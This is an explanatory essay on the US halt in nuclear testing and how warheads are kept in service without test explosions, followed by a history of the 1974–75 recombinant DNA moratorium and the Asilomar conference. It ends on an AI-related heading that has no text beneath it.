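On 29 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, beginning immediately. In November he defended the order by saying the United States was the only country that did not test. No country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017.

Officials interpreted the order differently. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was moving "quickly". Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, said people living near the Nevada site need not worry about a mushroom cloud, according to Kyiv Post's *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’*. Earlier that year, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, had told Congress, "I would not advise testing." But two days after Trump's statement, the United States for the first time cast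 the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the moratorium. Vladimir Putin said Russia would keep to its treaty obligations but would respond if others tested.

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that "equal basis" referred to secret testing by Russia and China. In the speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he accused Russia of supercritical tests and China of a decoupled explosion on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing.

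Outside experts could not settle the matter. The CTBTO's instruments had recorded two events that day, 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine their cause. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the signal was consistent with a single explosion but not with mining or an earthquake, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR found a signal consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no seismic event at the test site that day in public databases.

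The United States may have better evidence than it has published. Even so, a return to open testing would be a poor response to the very small tests that China and Russia are accused of conducting. If they are conducting such tests, they are probably learning something about warhead safety and simple designs, which the United States studied with full-scale explosions decades ago. A return to open testing would let them study much more.

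Some members of Congress tried to make it harder to resume testing. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require 180 days' notice of any test and a vote of Congress to approve it. A test in response to a foreign test would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

The moratorium was still in place in autumn 2026. In September Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year but was probably still exploring its options. The Russian outlet Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry had called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. The NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to improve its detection of decoupled tests.

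Small experiments could also be checked without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that they stayed subcritical. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits in October 2026. If the visits included the two countries' test sites, they could help resolve future accusations like those made over 2020.

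## How nuclear warheads are kept in service without test explosions

American warheads have grown old because the United States stopped making new ones in 1989, three years before its last test. Other nuclear states that endorsed the test ban treaty kept making warheads and so had less reason to worry about old ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000). By 2000, many American weapons had outlived their expected life of about 13 years. Stockpile stewardship, which replaced testing in 1993, therefore has to establish whether old warheads would still explode as intended and replace parts before they fail.

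### Why a stored warhead changes

A warhead's radioactive materials irradiate the plastics, explosives and metals inside it. Weapons scientists compare an ageing warhead to a car whose upholstery has turned brittle and whose dashboard has cracked after years in the sun.

Most of the public argument is about the pit, the plutonium core of the primary. When an atom of plutonium-239 decays, it leaves behind uranium and helium and knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. Enough of this damage could change how the metal behaves when explosives compress it. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, reviewed the evidence for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They found that much of the damage repairs itself as atoms settle back into position. Aged plutonium also showed no sign of the small voids that radiation opens in some metals in nuclear reactors,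 causing them to swell. If only the mix of elements changed, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years. Old plutonium is also stronger than new plutonium, but scientists had measured this only in slow tests under ordinary conditions and did not know whether it matters in an implosion.

Tritium, one of the two gases that boost the primary, decays much faster. Half of it is gone in about 12 years, so technicians have to keep refilling the warheads. Williams (2026) told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the NNSA had raised tritium production from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025. If the 1992 halt had covered tritium production as well as tests, it would eventually have disabled the arsenal.

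Other kinds of aging are less predictable. The NNSA lists the aging of high explosives and other organic materials, and the corrosion of uranium and plutonium parts. In 2000 a Los Alamos scientist said nobody knew whether explosives become easier to set off by accident as they age. Electronics, batteries and other non-nuclear components make up most of a warhead, but engineers can test most of these directly because the tests don't require a nuclear explosion.

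### A year of stewardship

Each year technicians take apart a sample of stockpiled warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and chemical change. By 2000 they had found no major problem, although their inspections had led to some weapons being modified.

Scientists then investigate how the changes they find would affect an explosion. At a Nevada facility called JASPER, they subject small samples of plutonium to violent shocks and record how the metal responds. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) reports 193 of these experiments in the facility's first twenty years. To learn how plutonium older than any now in the stockpile will behave, they mix in plutonium-238, which decays so much faster that many decades of damage accumulates in a few years. X-ray machines at Los Alamos photograph imploding materials that move at more than 10,000 miles per hour.

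Subcritical experiments, in which any chain reaction dies out, come closest to a test. The NNSA conducted one called Twin Peaks in 2024, and officials want to do three a year by the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scorpius, a new machine in Nevada, will take X-ray images of these experiments, but its construction is behind schedule. To study the second stage of a warhead, Livermore uses a giant laser that can make a tiny quantity of fuel fuse. In April 2025, a shot using 2.08 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules of energy.

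None of these experiments reproduces a whole explosion, so scientists combine the results in computer simulations. El Capitan, the NNSA's largest supercomputer, can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations per second. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, the simulations draw on inspections, experiments and records of past nuclear tests. The old tests are valuable partly because some went wrong, and a program that can explain an unexpected result deserves more trust than one that matches only the successes. In the 1990s archivists began copying data from more than 1,000 tests into databases and filming interviews with retiring designers. They were surprised by how much of the designers' knowledge had been passed on only by word of mouth.

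The cycle ends with the annual assessment by the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command. Their reports on the weapons' safety, reliability and performance go through the secretaries of energy and defence to the president and Congress. Victor Reis, a chief architect of stewardship, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the procedure was created because Pentagon officials feared that if scientists found a serious fault, politicians would be too committed to a test ban to let them test. A formal report each year would make such a finding hard to suppress. The directors can report urgent problems without waiting for the annual assessment.

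### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether a warhead is good enough. They divide an explosion into stages and identify what must happen at each one for the next to succeed. The NNSA asked JASON in 2004 to review the method, and JASON's review called these requirements "gates". The most important gate is the energy of the primary. If the primary produces too little, the secondary "will fail completely", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*.

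The margin, M, is the distance between the performance scientists expect from a warhead and the point at which it would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far wrong they might be about that distance. If M is smaller than U, the warhead might fail even though scientists' best estimate is that it will work. To be confident in the warhead, they therefore need M/U to be comfortably above 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a primary must yield at least 7 kilotons to ignite the secondary, and scientists expect a new primary to yield 10 kilotons, so M is 3 kilotons. If U is 1 kiloton, M/U is 3.

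Now suppose that ageing reduces the primary's yield by 0.02 kilotons a year, give or take 0.02. After 50 years the expected yield is 9 kilotons and M has fallen to 2. U has grown to 2, because the uncertainty about ageing adds 1 kiloton to the original 1. The ratio of M to U is now 1, so the laboratory can no longer vouch for the warhead.

There are two remedies. Experiments might show that the estimate of ageing was right to within 0.005 kilotons a year and cut the original uncertainty to 0.75 kilotons. U at 50 years would then be 1 and the ratio 2, without any change to the warhead. Engineers could also add more boost gas, which would return M to 3 if it restored the kiloton lost to ageing.

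| Invented example | Expected yield (kilotons) | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 years old, ageing poorly understood | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 years old, after experiments | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 years old, after experiments and with more boost gas | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Hemley and colleagues define a pit's lifetime as the time until M equals U. Let M₀ and U₀ be the values for a new warhead, S the yearly loss of margin and δS the uncertainty in S. If the uncertainties simply add up, the lifetime is

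T = (M₀ − U₀) / (S + δS).

In the example this gives (3 − 1) / (0.02 + 0.02), or 50 years, before the experiments, and (3 − 0.75) / (0.02 + 0.005), or 90 years, after them. A pit's official lifetime can therefore change when scientists learn more, even if the pit stays the same. It also depends on statistical choices. If the two sources of error are independent, they can be combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, which raises the first answer from 50 years to 67. Hemley and colleagues warned that such choices matter most for warheads with little margin to begin with, such as the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Its designers wanted a high yield for its weight, which left its primary with a small margin "under the best of circumstances", according to the National Academies.

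The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* judged the method "sound and valuable". But U, the estimated uncertainty, can include only the errors that scientists have thought of. In the early 1960s Los Alamos trusted its calculations for the redesigned W52 enough to field the warhead without a test, so the lab would presumably have given it a ratio of margin to uncertainty well above 1. The first test of the redesign produced a fraction of the expected yield.

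### How long the plutonium lasts

In 2006 the weapons laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). Hemley and colleagues found credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years for most types of primary, and a clear way to fix the others. On that estimate, a pit made in 1985 would last until at least 2085. Nearly all American pits date from before 1989, when the Rocky Flats factory in Colorado closed. The few newer pits that entered the stockpile came mainly from a run of 31 that Los Alamos made for the W88 between 2007 and 2011.

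JASON's later advice was less reassuring. In 2019 it wrote a two-page assessment that called for the United States to re-establish pit production "expeditiously" (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). Its next full study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), finished in March 2026, was more reassuring than the 2019 assessment but less so than the earlier advice. It reported that scientists had begun to see some effects of ageing after 2010, in both old and artificially aged plutonium, but that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and the changes did not call present performance into question.

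The published summary gives no new lifetimes. JASON expects updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by 2030, and warns that some statistical analyses of old test data are "difficult, and risky", because the tests were not designed to measure ageing. For now the evidence supports leaving the existing pits in service, but the 100-year figure is almost twenty years old and may rise or fall.

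### Refurbishment and its cost

The NNSA deals with other ageing parts through life extension programmes. The mildest form is refurbishment, in which engineers replace a component with a nearly identical one. They can also reuse a surplus pit or secondary from another type of warhead, or replace components with modern designs that are easier to make and have more margin. The programmes of 2025 and 2026 range from repairs to new warheads.

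| Warhead | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W88 Alteration 370 | Upgrade of a submarine missile warhead, with fresh conventional explosive | Last unit finished in December 2025 |
| W80-4 | Life extension for a new air-launched cruise missile | First complete warhead due in 2027 |
| B61-13 | Version of an air-dropped bomb for harder and larger targets | First unit finished in May 2025 |
| W80-5 | Warhead for a new sea-launched cruise missile | In development |
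| W87-1 | Replacement for the W78, a land-based missile warhead | First unit due in the early 2030s |
| W93 | New submarine missile warhead | Production due in the mid-2030s |

Most of these dates come from Williams's testimony. NNSA (2026) announced in September that its Tennessee plant had finished a major component for the last B61-13 bombs seven months early.

Stewardship cost about $4.5 billion a year in 2000. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the NNSA $20.38 billion for its weapons work, and a separate law added $3.89 billion, mostly for use that year. The agency requested $27.44 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

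Those sums overstate the cost of doing without tests, because they also pay for guards, new factories and new warheads. The research, computing and engineering that replaced testing received $3.31 billion of the $20.38 billion. Another $5.91 billion went on maintaining, modernising and dismantling warheads. For 2027, the NNSA requested more for pit production ($4.9 billion) than for all of its research ($4.57 billion).

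### Do small changes add up?

Every repair makes a warhead slightly different from the one that exploded successfully in Nevada. Some of the original materials are no longer available or are too hazardous to use, and new factories don't work exactly as the old ones did. Engineers may have good reason to think each difference is harmless, but after decades of repairs the old test may be weak evidence of how the weapon in service would perform. One Livermore designer said in 2000 that having to remake major components without a test could push the laboratory "out of our comfort zone into the red zone".

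JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009), written at the NNSA's request, found no evidence that accumulated changes from ageing and repairs had made it riskier to certify the warheads then deployed. It concluded that life extension programmes like those already carried out could keep these warheads in service for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". The military had relaxed its requirements for some warheads, but JASON attributed this to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, not to ageing or repairs. JASON was more worried that inspections of stockpiled weapons were "becoming inadequate" and that unstable plans and a declining work environment threatened to drive away experts.

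The laboratory directors thought the public summary was too optimistic. George Miller, who had defended testing in 1987 and now ran Livermore, wrote that its findings on the life of the stockpile understated the risks. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos pointed out that more knowledge would not necessarily bring more confidence, since nobody can predict what research will show. In the example above, an experiment may show that M is smaller than everyone thought. Yet Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* reports that in April 2010 all three directors said that life extension without tests carried "an acceptable level of risk".

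JASON's finding relied on calculations and experiments that critics doubt, and nobody has exploded a refurbished warhead to check them. According to a 2019 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quoted by The Washington Times (2020), there were virtually no data on the nuclear performance of stockpiled weapons "in their current state" comparable to the data from tests of new weapons.

Tests would have filled this gap only partly. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former chief scientist of the NNSA says that tests normally used specially instrumented devices instead of stockpile weapons, and that designers usually planned them to succeed, not to find the point of failure. One successful explosion would also reveal little about variation among hundreds of warheads.

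However, an undetected defect common to one type of weapon would now disable a larger share of the arsenal, because the number of main types had fallen from 24 to seven by 2000. The best protection is probably to change the nuclear components as little as possible and to add margin where changes are unavoidable.

### A forecast from 1995

Clinton endorsed a zero-yield treaty in August 1995. Soon afterward, *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a paper Spring (1995) wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that a reliable stockpile "cannot be maintained without testing" and that Clinton had therefore committed the country to "unilateral nuclear disarmament". Spring noted that a panel led by Sidney Drell had concluded in 1990 that tests were necessary, while a JASON group also led by Drell had just concluded that they were not. Even the JASON group thought that very small tests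 could add to long-term confidence. Spring also predicted that without tests the Minuteman III, a land-based missile first deployed in 1970, would never have a successor.

The annual assessments have not supported the main forecast. By early 2000 the laboratory directors and the two secretaries had certified the stockpile as safe and reliable four years in a row. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2024 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2023) described the weapons as "safe, secure, and effective", and Hruby and Adams (2024) told the Senate that the NNSA had "once again certified" them. The Heritage Foundation itself later conceded, in *America’s New Quest for Adequate Nuclear Deterrence*, that stewardship had "sufficed" for twenty-four years, though it did not rule out a future need to test. The Minuteman III is due to be replaced by Sentinel, a new missile that will at first carry an existing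 warhead, a possibility Spring had overlooked.

A certificate records officials' confidence in the warheads, which no test explosion has confirmed. Merri Wood, a senior designer at Los Alamos, called stewardship without testing "a religious exercise, not science", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Spring's forecast has not been refuted as a claim about physics, but it was wrong about what the United States could do. Commanders and presidents of both parties have relied on the weapons for more than thirty years, and no annual assessment has led a president to order a test. Even after President Trump's order of October 2025, the budget request for 2027 had no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

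### Did development stop?

The United States began giving old warheads new uses within a few years of its last nuclear test. In the 1990s the laboratories adapted an existing bomb to burrow into the ground before exploding and fielded it as the B61-11 without a nuclear test. Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, boasted that stewardship could "meet new military requirements" as well as keep old weapons safe. The B61-13 gives the president further options against hardened targets.

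The W93 goes further by adding a new warhead to the submarine force. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that the NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on production. A new team aims to demonstrate novel weapons within two years and have them ready for the military two years after that. One defence bill before Congress in the summer of 2026 would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

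Making new pits is the most disputed part of this work. Congress requires the NNSA to be able to make 80 a year, using Los Alamos and a second factory at Savannah River in South Carolina. The agency has tentatively budgeted $25 billion for the second factory. A House bill would raise the requirement to 180 a year by 2050. In February 2026, an NNSA official set Los Alamos the goal of making 60 a year by the end of 2028, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026).

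The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that these pits are for new warheads, because the old ones are not wearing out. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, also accuse the NNSA of cutting corners on safety. These critics seem to be right about the immediate purpose. The NNSA's own plan ties the start of pit production to the W87-1, and JASON's 2026 findings give no age-related reason to hurry. But JASON also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits, in case ageing causes trouble later. A factory built in case old warheads need replacement pits can also make pits for new warheads, so outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves.

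Other countries have also kept building warheads. China has not openly tested since 1996, but *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads and is producing more.

### What the halt prevented and what it slowed

As far as is publicly known, the halt in testing has kept the United States from fielding a warhead whose nuclear design differs greatly from anything it has tested. The laboratory directors who accepted life extension without tests in 2010 had in mind replacement parts "based on previously tested designs". A country with no test record could probably build a working simple fission bomb, but it would be much less sure of a boosted one and would have very little confidence in a two-stage weapon.

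Laboratories have pursued new warheads that stay close to tested designs, but progress has been slow. For the sturdier replacement warhead that they worked on until 2008, designers started from tested designs and increased the yield of the primary, which gave it more margin to ignite the secondary. The National Academies concluded that analyzing margins and uncertainties could help to certify such a warhead without a test. JASON was more cautious in 2007. It said that certification would need new experiments, better computer tools and a clearer link to old test data, according to Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW*.

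The W93 is due to enter production more than forty years after the last American test. The halt in testing is only partly responsible for that gap. For years after the Cold War the military wanted few new warheads, and Williams blames decades of underinvestment for the poor state of the factories. Even if the test site had stayed open, the country would have had nowhere to make pits in quantity.

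The halt in testing did not limit the range or accuracy of the missiles that carry warheads. Designers can also keep working on new warheads as long as their governments fund them, but the more a new design differs from the tested ones, the harder it will be to certify by calculation alone. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore fear the new American programmes could "result in demands to resume explosive testing".

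## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and 1975

Biologists partly suspended recombinant DNA research in July 1974, when the technique was only about two years old. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had been in service for years when testing stopped. The moratorium on recombinant DNA work lasted seven months and ended with rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead.

### Cutting and joining DNA

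DNA holds the instructions a cell follows to make proteins. Around 1970 biologists were learning to cut it with restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to destroy foreign DNA. One of these enzymes, EcoR1, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any other piece cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it came from.

To study a joined molecule, a biologist needs many copies of it. Many bacteria contain plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves separately from the rest of the cell's DNA. If a biologist cuts a plasmid open, inserts a fragment of frog DNA and returns the plasmid to a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants will carry the frog DNA. A single cell of *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, can multiply into 100 billion in a day, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

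Making recombinant DNA was difficult at first. Paul Berg's group at Stanford made the first hybrid molecule with six enzymes, a set that probably no other laboratory had. Then Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, found a way to do it with two. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had put a plasmid carrying genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where the genes worked.

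*E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg's group had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist who heard about the plan from Mertz in June 1971, telephoned Berg to object. If the altered bacteria settled in people's guts and the viral genes caused cancer there, cancer might spread like an infection. Berg was outraged at first, but after talking to colleagues and friends, he could not rule out a risk to other people in the laboratory. He stopped the experiment that December.

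There was reason to doubt the danger, because most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which biologists generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). But many of the people taking up the technique were biochemists with little training in handling microbes. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled that they did not know the usual procedures for protecting themselves from infection.

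After the experiment with tetracycline resistance, other laboratories began asking for plasmids. Some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

### What the Berg letter asked for

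The committee published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

1. making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
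2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

A third type of experiment joined animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. The committee asked only that plans for such experiments be "carefully weighed", because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists three types of delayed experiment, but scientists could consider the risks of the third type, go ahead, and still comply with the committee's request.

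Other genetics research could continue. A biologist could still join harmless genes from two bacteria, although the committee advised against taking any such experiment lightly. Nobody had to destroy existing hybrids, since the signatories agreed only "not to initiate" experiments of the first two types. The request did not cover work on natural tumour viruses, which were a known hazard.

The committee admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would postpone some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also wanted an international meeting early in 1975. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the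 hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

### How the Asilomar conference ended the halt

Researchers stopped only some of their work, and they agreed to resume it at a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. People often remember a wider halt. For example, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) was introduced on American public radio with the statement that "researchers voluntarily stopped work and gathered in California".

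About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work "should proceed" with suitable safeguards. The participants had hardly any new data on the hazards, but they had a plausible way to contain them, which was the other condition in the Berg letter. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with a level of containment.

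| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer, if the bacteria lack them | Defer |
| Making disease-causing bacteria resistant to more antibiotics | Defer | Moderate- or high-risk containment |
| Joining animal virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate-risk containment, usually with weakened bacteria |
| Copying random fragments of mammal DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk containment with weakened bacteria |
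| Copying frog DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Low-risk containment with the safest bacteria available |
| Joining harmless DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No specific limit | At least low-risk containment |

The new rules were looser than the moratorium for the experiments it had stopped, but stricter for much of the work it had not restricted. They also kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet, including copying toxin genes, copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

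In practice, some experiments had to wait a little longer because the weakened bacteria they required were still being developed. The moratorium had allowed this safety work, and without it the participants would have had much less to offer in exchange for lifting the halt. Cohen and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, had both signed the Berg letter, but at Asilomar they voted against the organisers' statement, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate.

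### One experiment under the rules

Suppose a biologist studies a monkey's genes by cutting up all of its DNA and growing the fragments in *E. coli*. The biologist doesn't know what each fragment contains, and one might contain a dormant virus that can infect people.

The Asilomar rules required two kinds of barrier for this experiment. Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory. At the moderate-risk level, staff wore gloves when handling infectious material, moved samples inside safety cabinets and worked in a room with limited access and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so air leaked in rather than out. Biological containment means using bacteria and plasmids that are unlikely to survive or spread if they escape. Once the biologist had identified a fragment and shown that it was harmless, they could relax the precautions as safer bacteria became available.

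The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological one from EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as in laboratories that handle the most dangerous known microbes. EK1 required the standard K-12 strain, and EK2 required a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required scientists to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

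The two scales worked together. If someone poured a day's growth of 100 billion EK2 bacteria down a sink, about 1,000 would be expected to survive. With a dangerous enough gene, that might still be too many, so physical barriers still mattered. Larger cultures would leave more survivors, which helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar treated large-scale work as a separate danger. According to Grace, the weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

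The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught the technique. By then, scientists had carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Rules for some products changed more slowly. Berg and Singer, who had both helped organise Asilomar, complained that a plant with a few known genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than one with unknown changes from ordinary breeding.

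### Did everyone observe the halt?

Berg and Singer wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine and Grace both repeat the claim. It is probably close to true of the scientists the letter was meant for. They worked in a small field and wanted to publish, so anyone who did a deferred experiment would have had to hide the result or admit to it in print. The organisers had not been sure that people would comply.

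But nobody inspected laboratories, and the claim comes largely from people who led the effort. It is hard to see how they could have known about unpublished work in companies or military laboratories. Companies were interested, and scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle came to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Grace found that industry followed the NIH guidelines without being officially bound by them. This is encouraging, but it concerns a later period, and the guidelines allowed most work.

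The claim is hardest to defend in the case of the Soviet Union. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but in 1973 and 1974 its government set up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons, run largely through an organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists later developed antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria, work very close to the first type of experiment in the Berg letter. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989. Neither Berg and Singer nor the National Library of Medicine mentions it.

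Soviet weapons scientists were probably not ready to do the deferred experiments by February 1975, so they may never have broken the moratorium. If they were behind, a longer halt would have given them time to catch up while their Western colleagues waited. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that an open research community can restrain itself for a few months, but no evidence that it can restrain a government that sees a military use for the work.

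### What stayed in use

Laboratories kept their older methods, their bacterial strains and the hybrids they had already made. These were an installed base only in a limited sense, because a plasmid can be stored in a freezer and its loss mainly affects the scientist who wanted to study it. The Asilomar participants noted that the technique had so far had "no practical application".

Products took longer than scientists at Asilomar expected. Human insulin made by altered bacteria reached patients in 1982, and Berg and Singer date the steady growth in products to the mid-1980s. A halt at that point would have raised the questions that the nuclear laboratories faced after 1992. The manufacturer would have had to keep growing its bacteria in large tanks, correct any faults that appeared and perhaps replace the strain. Regulators would have had to decide which of those jobs counted as new genetic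 engineering, a decision nobody had to make in 1974.

The committee selected experiments to halt based on the harm they might do, and left the rest of the field open. This made the halt easier to comply with, but it relied on scientists to judge in advance which experiments belonged on the list, and they admitted that their guesses were crude. The 1976 rules were easier to correct than a ban would have been, because new evidence could place one type of experiment under stricter or looser rules without reopening the whole dispute.

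### Why scientists complied

The field was small, and its leaders were the first to sign the call for a halt. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote that the signatories read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". They included Berg, Cohen and Boyer, who were best placed to gain from ignoring the halt. A junior scientist who wanted to carry on would have had to defy people who might later referee their work or employ them.

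It also helped that the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke its guidelines. This power was informal during the moratorium, but scientists knew that the committee had asked the NIH to get involved. They also feared that the government would write the rules if they did not. Congress never passed a law on the research, although Grace notes that the council in Cambridge, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a temporary ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

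The shortness of the halt may have mattered most. Scientists who put off an experiment in July 1974 could expect a conference within months, and most would eventually get to do the experiment. The letter did not require proof of safety before work resumed. If the halt had had no end date, or had required evidence nobody knew how to produce, scientists would have had to give up a line of research, and several of the field's leaders were already impatient. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine.

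The halt might not have held if the danger had been real. Grace doubts that the scientists would have closed down a large area of research over a shared sense of moderate risk, given how much they wanted to continue and to avoid outside regulation. They never faced that choice, because evidence soon suggested that the research was safer than they had feared.

### A narrow agenda

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. One working group still warned of military uses and recommended an international treaty against them. Krimsky objected that the scientists concentrated on experiments they currently wanted to do and so ignored commercial ventures and possible misuse.

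Some scientists had wanted a much broader debate. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith, whose Harvard team had just isolated a single gene from a bacterium, called a press conference to warn that governments might abuse such work. Beckwith belonged to the radical group Science for the People. According to Peterson, such radicals wanted the public to help decide which research should go ahead, while more moderate reformers thought scientists should take the lead because they understood the risks.

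Berg and Singer replied that the agenda was deliberately narrow, because there was too little time at Asilomar and it was too early to discuss speculative, far-off applications. They have a point about the conference. Four days were barely enough to agree on containment, and a meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering human genes would probably have failed to agree on anything. Grace notes that stem-cell researchers later tried a similar process and apparently failed, because their main disagreements were not scientific.

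The defence is weaker for weapons, because the Soviet programme shows that the risk was not far off in 1975, and the experts on containment had no particular authority over it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation, more than any specific rule. That approach worked for accidents in laboratories where scientists wanted to be safe. Biologists have since had to return to deliberate misuse, including in disputes over dangerous viruses.

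### Asilomar in the AI debate of 2026

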